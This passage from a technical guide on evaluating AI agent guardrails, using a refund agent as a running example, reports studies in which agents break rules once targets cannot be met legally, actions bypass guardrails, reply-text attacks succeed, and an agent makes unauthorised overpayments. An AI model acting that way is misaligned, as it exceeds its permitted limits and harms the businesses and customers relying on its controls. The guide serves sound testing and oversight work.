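A tester can also switch a principle on and off in the agent's instructions. This tests the agent's own judgement, since no outside check enforces the principle. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, did this with six models in a four-by-four grid, where the agent had to reach a green square. The principles were never to step on red floor, never to pick up a blue key, and always to pick up a yellow ball before opening a door. The agent could reach the goal without breaking the principle in only half the scenarios.

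The principles reduced success even when a permitted route existed. In a scenario with a simple detour around the red floor, the average success rate fell from 80% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking followed the principles in 97% of runs, but its success rate when a permitted route existed fell from over 80% to 20%.

Potham also describes an "illusion of compliance", in which a model follows a rule only because it lacks the ability to break it. Llama 4 Scout obeyed the blue-key rule in 95% of runs, compared with 30% for the more capable Llama 4 Maverick, largely because Scout often failed to pick anything up. Without the runs in which the principle was off, Scout would look like the safer model.

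This was a pilot study with ten runs per model in each condition, and the models are old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current agents. Sankar and colleagues measured much smaller losses, which suggests that following rules need not reduce performance so much when the agent has a permitted way to finish and is told why an action was blocked.

Newer studies find more serious problems when agents have no permitted way to complete a task. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), all eight models obeyed the rules of a simulated trading task while they could meet their target legally. Once the target was too high to meet legally, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. It stayed at 0% in a comparison where the target didn't rise. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not finish within the rules. Among open-weight models, a prompt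 that encouraged persistence raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8%.

The refund agent's test set therefore needs some requests the agent can't grant, such as one from a customer whose 30 days ended last week. The agent should clearly refuse or hand the customer over to an employee, and the shop should score these cases separately from the ones the agent can complete.

### Outages and actions that bypass the check

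Guardrails can crash or time out. When that happens, a guardrail that "fails open" lets calls through, while one that "fails closed" stops them. Suppose the guardrail in the base-rate example times out on a random 5% of the 10,000 calls. If it fails open, about 14 or 15 forbidden refunds get through instead of 10. If it fails closed, it stops about 683 permitted refunds instead of 198.

For payments, failing closed is usually better, because the shop can pay a delayed refund later but may never recover a wrong one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a guardrail for robots that fails closed for ordinary actions but still allows a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping or asking for help. Similarly, the refund agent could still tell the customer about the delay and pass the case to an employee.

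The shop can test this by causing faults on purpose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places small programs between the agent and its tools, models and guardrails. These programs can delay a response, raise an error or override a guardrail's decision. For each fault, the tester checks whether money moved, what the customer was told and whether anyone at the shop received an alert. The tester also needs to count the guardrail's own failures separately. Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software connecting it to the shop's records, not because of the policy.

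An action may also never reach the check. Akshathala and colleagues, for example, found in their logs that machines in live use changed state despite the guardrails. The refund shop can detect such bypasses by comparing the payment service's records with the guardrail's log, since any payment without a matching approval must have bypassed the check. It should repeat the comparison whenever it adds a tool that can move money or issue credit.

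An agent can do harm through the wording of a reply, without calling a tool. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel runs, attacks of this kind succeeded 41.0% of the time without the guard and 30.2% with it. A check on `issue_refund` can't stop the agent from promising a refund that the shop won't pay, so the output filter needs its own on/off test.

### Several guardrails that miss the same cases

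Adding a second guardrail helps less than expected if both miss the same actions. Yang tested a set of fixed rules and four LLM judges on the 1,119 labelled actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of those actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

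Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent guardrails:

n = ln(share that all miss) / ln(geometric mean of their separate miss rates)

For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent judge would have. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1.

A guardrail's score when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules cut the share of actions that the fixed rules missed or only sent for review from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that three judges together had missed. The rules and judges made nearly independent errors, but this may not hold elsewhere, because the developers had tuned or patched the rules on two of the three sets of actions. On the third set, the rules missed 52.9%, and their errors overlapped more with the judges' errors.

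False blocks accumulate as well. Two guardrails that each wrongly stop 2% of permitted refunds can together stop up to 4%, or 396 of the 9,900 in the base-rate example. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences for chatbots, estimated a false-refusal rate of 0.60 from tests of each safeguard separately, but measured a rate of 0.83 for the assembled system. The shop should therefore run the labelled calls through all its guardrails together, then remove one at a time to see what each contributes.

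### Tests by language and context

The check before a payment reads records and amounts, so it should work the same way in any language, but the filters that read messages may not. Suppose 95% of customers' messages to the shop are in English and a filter wrongly stops 1% of them, while the other 5% are in Farsi and it wrongly stops 21% of those. The overall rate is 2%, which hides the high error rate for Farsi. The tester needs a separate error rate for each language, and enough labelled messages in each to estimate it.

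*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes Mozilla.ai's tests of guardrails on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails often gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was in English or Farsi. They also approved claims they couldn't check, such as that an aid organisation existed. When the team gave the guardrails web search, the verdict stayed the same in 90% of comparisons, and the changes went in both directions. Guardrails didn't always use the tools they were given, and their use varied greatly with the underlying model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

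Local knowledge can matter more than general ability in a language. The most useful single improvement to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking company data, was a rule listing the Korean markings for restricted documents. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) starts from prompts collected locally in African countries, then translates the resulting policies and conversations into ten African languages, with people checking a sample. The local prompts cover situations that a translated American test set would miss, though machine translation can still make the wording unnatural.

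*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the built-in safety of 61 model configurations in ten languages, and some failed more often in English. The shop should also vary the situation within each language, because a filter that lets through a polite complaint about a kettle may wrongly block an angry one.

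## Whether a few principles work better than listed paths

The choice between listing acceptable paths and using a few principles depends on what the refund shop wants from its tests. It may want to find more faults, fail fewer good runs, get results that agree with human reviewers, spend fewer hours on writing and upkeep, keep its tests working when the tools change, or give an auditor something to check.

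The verdicts in this table are a matter of judgement, because researchers have measured only some of these things.

| Criterion | Principles, with rules and rubrics | Listed paths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Can catch wrong payments and false promises, but may miss a skipped step that no rule mentions | Catch skipped and misplaced steps, but not false promises | Measured, but not with equal budgets |
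| Good runs wrongly failed | Fewer | More, because agents find routes nobody listed | One small experiment |
| Agreement with human reviewers | Fair to good, depending on how specific the dimensions are | Unknown | Measured for rubrics only |
| Hours to write and maintain | Probably fewer for a flexible task | Probably fewer for a short, fixed procedure | Argued only |
| Survival of tool changes | Principles survive, but rules that name the tool need editing | Every path that uses the tool needs editing | Argued only |
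| Usefulness to an auditor | High if each rule cites its source | High if the procedure itself is fixed | Argued only |

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study seems to have given two groups of testers the same budget, asked one to work from principles and the other to list paths, and counted the planted faults each group found.

The closest test of this question is a refund experiment, *trajectory-judge* (Hadi Mohammadi, 2026). It used a simulated support desk with seven tools, 100 scripted correct runs and 300 faulty runs, each with a single planted fault. Eight rules, such as "no refund without an eligibility check", caught all 200 faults of four kinds. They missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and all 50 in which it added an invented promise to its reply.

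Mohammadi then added a ninth rule that required the steps to follow the script's exact order. He also tried an LLM judge that checked each step against the written procedure. None of these checks flagged any of the 100 correct scripted runs. The last column of the table shows the results for the 47 runs in which a real model drove the agent and the eight rules found no violation.

| Check | Policy not read (50 runs) | Invented promise (50 runs) | Real runs flagged (47) |
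|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 0 | 0 | 0, by selection |
| Fixed order | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| LLM judge | 50 | 9 | 4 |

Some of the 27 flags that make the fixed order look worst in the last column were probably right. In 17 runs, the agent passed the case to a person without doing the eligibility check its task required. In the other ten, it only made extra calls, such as escalating the same case twice. So the fixed order caught real omissions that the eight rules missed, but it also failed runs that many reviewers would accept. The judge did well here without a list of paths, but it missed 7 of the 13 runs that the rules or the outcome check had failed. The same small model drove the agent and judged it, so the comparison needs repeating.

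The judge's success also depended on its instructions. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked it only about the reply, it caught 6 of the 50 runs that had no policy look-up.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *ContractEval* that stronger judges missed many skipped steps. They took 200 correct runs of ten written procedures and planted six kinds of fault in each. GPT-5.4 missed 29% of the faulty runs even with a list of the required steps and their dependencies. It accepted 157 of the 200 runs with a step left out and 185 of the 200 with two steps swapped, which together made up nearly all its misses. These procedures were longer than Mohammadi's, which may explain part of the difference.

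Singh and colleagues' own method compares the run with a partial order, which fixes the order of two steps only where one depends on the other. A program using hand-checked descriptions of the required and actual steps caught every fault, which mainly confirms that the scoring works. When GPT-5.4 had to extract the actual steps from the text, the program still correctly classified 98% of cases as faulty or not faulty. A tester can therefore catch skipped and swapped steps without listing complete paths.

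Tests based on a list of what an agent may and may not do also find faults that ordinary tasks miss. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten systems where several agents hand work to one another. Of the 177 faults that could lead to a forbidden tool call, tests modelled on task-success benchmarks caught 50%, and tests modelled on a developer's quick checks caught 56%. A full set of 403 tests, with one for each agent, permitted tool, forbidden tool and handoff, caught all 177.

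This is weaker evidence for long lists than it looks. The full set was bound to catch every fault, because the researchers counted only faults that its tests could reveal, and it was several times larger than some of its rivals. It also lists individual permissions and handoffs, which are far fewer than paths. But 248 of its tests involved an attempt to use a forbidden tool, which agents rarely make unprompted. A team that works from principles should therefore write at least one test for each forbidden action that prompts the agent to attempt it.

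### The case for principles

The main argument for principles is that they allow good routes the tester did not foresee. Even checks on results can fail such routes. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed runs that a computer-use benchmark had marked as failures, and one judged 37 of them correct and the other 35. In one run, the agent had typed commands where the script was written for clicking through the program. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that the official checks of web benchmarks consistently underestimate success, while a GPT-4o judge tends to overestimate it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) puts the average gap from human success rates at 9.8% for the official checks and 5.9% for a better-designed judge. None of these checks is a list of paths, so these findings show only that narrow programmed checks can fail good runs.

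An LLM judge needs specific criteria, not just broad principles, to match human judgements well. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for web tasks with expert rankings. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.51 with generic dimensions such as helpfulness and fluency, 0.65 with dimensions written for web tasks, and 0.75 with dimensions that a model wrote for each type of task. A final filter raised it to 0.79 but kept only 61.5% of the pairs of runs.

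Five dimensions worked best in that study. A single dimension reached 0.61, and with more than six the dimensions began to overlap. This supports using a few dimensions, but not the same few for every task. Ding's method also worked for software repair, with a correlation of 0.77 against test results, but only after the model wrote new dimensions such as "Test Coverage". Ding did not test path matching, so we can't tell from these figures which approach agrees better with people.

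Agreement on individual criteria can be higher. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), people and an LLM judge gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common disagreement, people gave partial credit and the judge gave full credit.

Nobody seems to have measured how long either approach takes to write and maintain, and Singh and colleagues leave this to future work, but counting the edits gives a partial comparison. If the refund shop adds a fourth independent check, its six shortest paths become 24, while the rule about paying only after the checks gains one condition. If the shop merges `verify_identity` and `find_order` into one tool, it has to edit every path and that rule, but not the principle or the check that the customer received $40.

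Principles also take work, because someone has to turn each one into test cases. For a procedure with five steps and only one valid order, writing down the path is quicker.

### When the order is the requirement

When a customer phones her bank to dispute a payment, US rules require the bank to tell her during the call if it wants written confirmation, and to give her the address to send it to. An agent can file the dispute correctly without telling her any of this.

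*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a benchmark of 120 tasks from banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. Seven models achieved the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% of runs also met the process requirements. Four in five runs with the right outcome therefore broke at least one requirement.

The grading was strict, since one failed finding of any severity failed the run. Software-engineering experts reviewed the interpretation of the regulations, so a failure in the benchmark does not establish that a law was broken. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients, found a smaller gap. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule, and 164 of those lacked a necessary permission. Most permission failures across the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

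These results support strict rules about order, but not complete lists of paths. The bank's agent must give the notice before it asks the customer to confirm the draft, and the customer must confirm it before the dispute is submitted. The agent can ask its other questions in any order.

A broad score can hide the step that matters most. Sharma and colleagues scored three models on how well they followed workflow rules in simulated customer service. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 80.6 out of 100 against 63.7 and 59.2, but it was also the only one that skipped required identity checks before changing customers' accounts, which it did seven times. Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's violations came from sending a message and a tool call together, which lowered its score but rarely caused harm. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLM judges. The judges identified harmful side effects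 less often than any other failure, and such a side effect can be a single action in a run that otherwise did what the user asked.

Another reason to want explicit steps is that auditors need to trace a verdict back to a requirement. Yu and colleagues wrote 53 "rule cards" for this purpose. Each cites a regulation and states the obligation, the evidence to look for in the trace and the check to apply. A card for the refund agent could cite the shop's identity policy, require a successful `verify_identity` before `issue_refund`, and point to both calls in the trace. With only a list of paths, an auditor could see that the agent had departed from the list, but not why that mattered. The cards plausibly help auditors, but Yu and colleagues did not measure this.

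### Covering a few dimensions systematically

Testing along a few dimensions can still leave large gaps if the tester picks cases as they come to mind. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList in 2020 as an early answer to this problem for language models. It arranges tests in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as understanding negation, and whose columns are three types of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should move the answer in a known direction.

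Testers can apply the same grid to the refund agent. A typo in the complaint should not change the payment, and an earlier $20 refund should reduce it by $20. In a small user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. This is good evidence that organising tests by capability helps testers, although the study compared CheckList with unaided testing and the models did not use tools. Sharma and colleagues cite CheckList as a forerunner of their own work on agents.

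Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. Ten conditions that are each on or off can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, but six tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two conditions. In test A, all ten conditions are off. The table shows which of the other five tests have each condition on.

| Condition | On in tests |
|---|---|
| The item costs more than $100 | B, C, D |
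| The shop has already paid a partial refund | B, C, E |
| Delivery was more than 30 days ago | B, C, F |
| The message gives no order number | B, D, E |
| The order contains two items | B, D, F |
| The message is in Farsi | B, E, F |
| The customer is angry | C, D, E |
| The payment service times out | C, D, F |
| The customer also wants compensation | C, E, F |
| The customer says she has read the policy | D, E, F |

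Each condition is on in a different set of three tests. Any two of these sets share at least one test, where both conditions are on. Each set also has a test the other lacks, where only one of the two conditions is on, and in test A both are off. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 180 combinations to cover. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a set, so the shop can also use this measure to find gaps in its existing tests.

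A set of tests can include a pair of conditions without testing it. An earlier refund and a payment timeout occur together only in test C, but the order in test C is too old for a refund, so a correct agent never calls the payment service and the timeout never happens. The tests therefore miss a dangerous case, in which the agent looks for its payment after a timeout and mistakes the earlier refund for it. A seventh test, with only the timeout, the earlier refund, the Farsi message and the compensation request turned on, fixes this for every timeout pair that can occur. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists, can generate such sets of tests, but someone still has to specify which combinations make no sense.

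#### What software failures suggest about agents

The case for testing pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and found that relatively few conditions combined to cause each failure. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports that NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, concluded that the maximum was four to six conditions. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), testing combinations of two to four conditions finds more than 90% of failures. Testing pairs is therefore a starting point that requires few tests, but risky tasks need larger combinations. Covering every three-way combination of on/off conditions takes at least eight tests, because any three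 conditions have eight combinations.

The analogy with agents is weaker because agents behave randomly. In ordinary software, the combination that triggers a fault usually triggers it every time, so one test is enough. If the refund agent mishandles a particular pair in 10% of runs, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten. The shop would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95). Running each of the seven tests 29 times takes 203 runs, still far fewer than the 29,696 needed for all 1,024 combinations.

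Detecting a change between versions takes more runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a tester needs about 100 runs of each scenario to detect a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. At $5 to $15 per run, one comparison across 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj therefore adds "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail verdicts, for when there are too few runs to decide.

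Agents also respond to details that a list of conditions does not capture. The condition "angry customer" covers thousands of possible messages, and the agent may fail on only some of them. Nobody has shown that agents' failures involve as few conditions as the failures in the older studies, so the shop should vary the wording between repeats and add random cases.

### Combining principles, order rules and checkpoints

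The two approaches work well together if the shop uses each where it works best. Principles help the shop choose test cases, including requests that invite the agent to do something forbidden. Strict order rules cover the few steps where a mistake is dangerous, and required checkpoints cover steps that must happen at some point.

*VitaBench* (2025) uses a form of checkpoint. An LLM judge reads each run in overlapping sections and marks a rubric item as met once any section satisfies it. The run passes only if it meets every item. Like any-order matching, this scoring would accept a refund agent that paid the customer before verifying her identity. The shop can use checkpoints to test whether the agent read the message carefully, explained the amount and told the customer about the payment, but it needs an order rule for the three checks before payment.

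As with the shop's guardrail, the software around the agent can enforce such a rule. By default, the agent in Yu and colleagues' benchmark can only prepare a draft. The software submits it only once the customer has confirmed the details and only if they match. The agent can't submit too early, so the test can focus on what the software doesn't control, such as whether the agent gave the required notices.

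In 2025 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, described how it uses checkpoints to evaluate its customer-service agents. It evaluates whether the agent solved the customer's problem and whether it met expectations at key points along the way. When Meituan grades single replies, a separate check gives a score of −1 to those with serious rule violations, below the 0 for an ordinary unsatisfactory reply. Meituan's agents mostly follow fixed workflows, which makes checkpoints easy to place. An agent with more freedom needs checkpoints that describe what it must have established, such as "the customer owns this order", so that they still apply when it takes a different route.

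For the refund agent, the combined test could be short. It needs one order rule for the three checks, another for employee approval above $100, a check on the total paid for each order, and a rubric for the reply. The shop would run the test on the seven combinations above and on the out-of-task requests. The checking need not be expensive. Sharma and colleagues' tool, which combines order rules, forbidden sequences and a predicted plan, cost about $0.02 and took a little over two minutes per run.

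## Deciding whether the agent is fit for release

The shop has to decide whether to release the refund agent based on its completion rate, the number of wrong payments it made, its consistency score and a judge's marks for its replies. As when scoring a single run, good results on other measures must not make up for paying an impostor.

### Gates for severe violations, thresholds for the rest

Even the safety score from Rabanser and colleagues, which combines the frequency and severity of violations, can hide the worst ones. Suppose the refund agent follows every rule in 980 of 1,000 runs. In 12 of the remaining 20, it pays an impostor (severity 1, the maximum), and in the other eight it breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25).

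Average severity = (12 × 1 + 8 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.70

Safety = 1 − 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.986

The score rounds to 0.99, yet at 10,000 requests a year this agent would pay 120 impostors. An agent that never paid an impostor but broke a minor rule in 5.6% of runs would get exactly the same score. If all 20 violations had the maximum severity, the score would still be 0.98.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, and they suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to production. But this agent would pass a minimum of 0.98 for the combined safety score. The shop needs a limit on the number of severe violations, which the agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

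Completion and consistency can have thresholds instead. If the agent narrowly misses one, a manager might accept the result, or release the agent for some requests only, and record the reason, but nobody should be able to waive the gate. The shop should apply the completion threshold to each type of task separately, because ordinary refunds outnumber difficult ones and would dominate an overall average.

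### How many clean runs a gate needs

The calculation for the 200 out-of-task requests works for any number of clean runs. If the agent commits a severe violation in a share p of independent runs, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n runs without one. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, so the shop, at 10,000 requests a year, could still face about 100 severe violations annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Statisticians call the 3/n shortcut the rule of three. Researchers in emergency medicine recommend it for complications that haven't yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

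The calculation assumes that the shop runs the test once. An agent with a 1% violation rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs with no violations. If the shop makes a small change after each failure and retests, and none of the changes helps, the agent has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The shop should therefore record every attempt and use new requests each time.

A clean result, meaning a test run with no harmful output, is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible models, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without harm. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two. Kaur audited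 eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Tests that provoke the failure need fewer runs. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on both models provides no evidence either way. The shop therefore has reason to test dangerous situations directly, such as a timeout after the payment has gone through, before running thousands more ordinary requests.

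#### Why repeats count for less

The rule of three applies only to independent runs, and repeated runs of one request are rarely independent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 coding problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the repeats added little information. Treating every run as independent produced confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by at most 14%.

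A standard formula converts repeated runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per request. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. Its median in the coding experiment was 0.74. If the refund agent's violations were as strongly correlated, five runs of each of 60 requests would be worth about 76 independent runs, not 300. If the test found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would then be about 4% instead of 1%. Even with unlimited repeats, the 60 requests would be worth no more than about 81 independent runs (60/0.74).

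LLM judges have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The coding tasks needed only one reply each, and most models ran at a low temperature, so an agent with many steps may vary more between runs. But a tester who has seen no violations can't estimate how strongly violations are correlated, so it is safest to count each different request once and to make the requests differ in more than wording. Measuring consistency still requires repeats, so the shop needs thousands of different requests for the gate and a smaller set that it repeats. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend running each problem two or three times in a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

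### A release decision for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has been live for several months when the shop wants to switch to a newer version of the model. The shop writes down its requirements before testing, and counts any payment to the wrong person, for the wrong amount or made twice as a severe violation. It then runs the updated agent on a copy of its systems, once on each of 3,000 different requests with the guardrail set to block, and repeats a separate set of 100 requests five times. All the numbers are illustrative.

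| Test | Required | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Components** | | | |
| Right tool and arguments | At least 97% | 98% | Yes |
| Memory recall | At least 95% | 96% | Yes |
| Labelled forbidden calls that the guardrail catches | At least 98% | 99% | Yes |
| **Whole agent** | | | |
| Severe violations that take effect (gate) | None in 3,000 runs | 6 | No |
| Runs with an attempted violation | At most 1% | 2% | No |
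| Right outcome, for every type of task | At least 90% | 85% for the worst type | No |
| Four successes in a row on the same request | At least 85% | 88% | Yes |
| Permitted refunds wrongly blocked | At most 1% | 0.6% | Yes |

All the component scores pass, but the agent fails the gate, so the shop keeps the old model in service. The results by task type show where the problem is.

| Type of task | Runs | Right outcome | Attempted violations | Executed violations |
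|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 2,000 | 97% | 12 | 0 |
| Order with an earlier partial refund | 300 | 85% | 36 | 6 |
| Request the agent must refuse | 500 | 97% | 9 | 0 |
| Payment timeout | 200 | 95% | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **3,000** | **95.7%** | **60** | **6** |

The agent overpaid in 2% of the cases with an earlier refund, although its overall completion rate was 95.7% and 99.8% of runs had no executed violation.

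With the old model, the agent attempted 15 violations on the same 3,000 requests, and the guardrail stopped them all. The new agent attempted 60, and the guardrail stopped 54. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend measuring the share of unsafe actions that a system intercepts before they take effect, which is 90% for the new agent. The shop should report the number of attempts beside this share, because if attempts double and the guardrail still stops 90%, wrong payments double too.

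#### Finding the responsible part

The shop looks for the first step that went wrong in each of the 60 traces. The visible mistake is always a bad `issue_refund` request, but 48 of the requests came after the scaffold had replaced a long conversation with a summary written by the model. In 42 of these runs, the summary listed all the checks as complete when the agent had not yet read the policy. The guardrail blocked those refunds. In the other six, the summary left out an earlier $20 refund, so the agent paid $60 instead of $40. The guardrail allowed these payments because all three checks had succeeded and the amount was below $100.

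Something else might also make long conversations harder for the new model. To find out, the shop replays 500 of them, swapping the summaries between the two models. The table gives the number of runs with an attempted violation.

| | Summaries by the old model | Summaries by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model continues the run** | 4 | 39 |
| **New model continues the run** | 5 | 43 |

The summaries clearly make the difference, whichever model continues the run.

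The component tests missed this because the memory test used conversations so short that the model never had to write a summary. The guardrail test used labelled calls from the old agent's traces, and none of them was an overpayment after a partial refund.

Pan and colleagues assign failures to a technical component, the agent's operating loop, the agent's conduct, or the network of agents and its governance, and a serious incident can involve several of these. In the refund case, the summary omitted a fact, and the agent acted on the summary without checking the payment records and made an unauthorised payment. Changing only the instructions for writing summaries would leave the guardrail unable to detect the next overpayment.

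The shop therefore changes both the scaffold and the guardrail. The scaffold now keeps a separate record of completed checks and earlier refunds, which it adds to every prompt. The guardrail now reads the payment records and blocks any refund that would bring the total refunded above the price of the order.

#### Which tests to repeat

Pan and colleagues say that when a prompt, model, tool or policy changes, developers should document the change and retest every part it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. This fix affects quite a few parts.

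| Test | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, with long conversations | The scaffold now stores facts differently |
| Guardrail on labelled calls | Yes, with earlier refunds added | The new check could miss overpayments or block permitted refunds |
| Mock model that requests $60 when $40 is due | New test | It checks that the guardrail now blocks this overpayment |
| Whole agent, with the guardrail off and on | Yes, on new requests | The extra record changes the prompt in every run |
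| Consistency | Yes | The changed prompt may affect it |
| `verify_identity` with forged details | No | Neither change affects this tool |

The shop starts with the mock and the component tests because they take few resources to run. It also keeps the six failed cases as permanent tests, but doesn't count them among the 3,000 new requests, since it designed the fix around them.

Suppose the fixed agent meets every requirement, with no severe violations in 3,000 runs. The upper bound of 0.1% applies only to that mix of requests. Only 300 of the runs involved an earlier refund, so the bound for those cases is still 1%. The shop could run another 2,700 such cases, or it could release the agent now and have an employee approve every refund on an order that has already had one until the shop has more evidence. The second option is probably better for a small shop, because these orders are uncommon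 and an employee can check one in a few minutes.

### Watching for drift after release

Before switching customers to the new version, the shop can run it in shadow mode, which AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends in addition to component and whole-system tests. The new agent receives copies of real requests but can't make payments or send messages. This reveals requests that the shop didn't think to test. However, the customer is replying to the old agent, so if the new agent asks a different question, the copied conversation soon stops making sense. AWS also advises practising going back to an earlier version, because a team that first tries it during an incident may discover missing permissions or mismatched tools.

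After release, the shop should track attempted and executed violations as rates for each type of task. Thirty attempts in 10,000 requests one month and 45 in 15,000 the next are the same rate. Violations also tend to come in clusters, which can create false trends. Pan and colleagues found this in records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall slightly over two years, but the change was indistinguishable from zero once they allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts.

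A few fixed cases, which Pan and colleagues call sentinel cases, help to show why an agent's results have got worse. The shop can run the same 50 requests every day, using the live `find_order` tool and a test payment service. If the agent starts to fail them, something in the agent or its tools has changed. If it still passes them while results for real customers get worse, the customers' requests have probably changed. A sentinel order delivered 29 days ago would have exposed the warehouse update that replaced delivery dates with dispatch dates.

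#### Variation as a warning sign

An average can also stay level while the agent becomes less dependable. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the variation within each category of task along three dimensions. Quality is whether the result is correct, suitability is whether the agent followed its instructions and the proper process, and efficiency is whether the result was worth the time, computing and human review it took. For the refund agent, the measures could be whether the payment was right, whether the agent made the required checks, and how many minutes an employee spent correcting each case.

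Suppose two types of refund both have a 95% success rate over eight weeks. One stays between 94% and 96% each week, while the other moves between 80% and 100%. With 100 requests a week, the weekly rate would usually vary by chance between about 91% and 99%, so the shop should investigate the second type.

The idea is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. Boston and colleagues made 220 runs of an early-stage audit agent on sets of fictional company documents. They inserted one error into each of 100 sets and expected the variation to distinguish those runs from clean ones, but it did not. The agent read every document as if it were an invoice, so it produced the same flood of warnings whether or not the documents contained an error. The experiment does show that a serious fault in how the parts fit together can hide every smaller mistake, so developers should fix such faults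 first.

Boston and colleagues still argue that variation distinguishes different kinds of fault. They measure it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.02 for a monitor that gave about 46 warnings per run, and 1.25 for two monitors that together averaged 0.44. But random warnings averaging 0.44 per run would have a coefficient of about 1.5, so the high figure may only mean that these warnings were rare.

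They also sorted the warnings by severity, using four levels adapted from a US military safety standard. This reduced 10,453 warnings to 243 for people to investigate. However, Boston and colleagues report that 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. They had assigned each monitor a severity in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the sorting can pick out serious cases among warnings of the same kind.

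### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Government has added requirements for agents to its technical standard for AI. Its agencies must evaluate agents continuously, and four criteria set out what to cover:

- **Robustness:** how the agent handles unexpected situations, whether it stays within its constraints and access controls, and how often it completes its tasks. Agencies must also review and revalidate it periodically.
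- **Tools:** whether the agent picks the right tool and passes accurate values, and whether the tools respond consistently and recover from faults.
- **Environment:** whether the surrounding systems and data influence the agent badly, and whether it acts within their limits.
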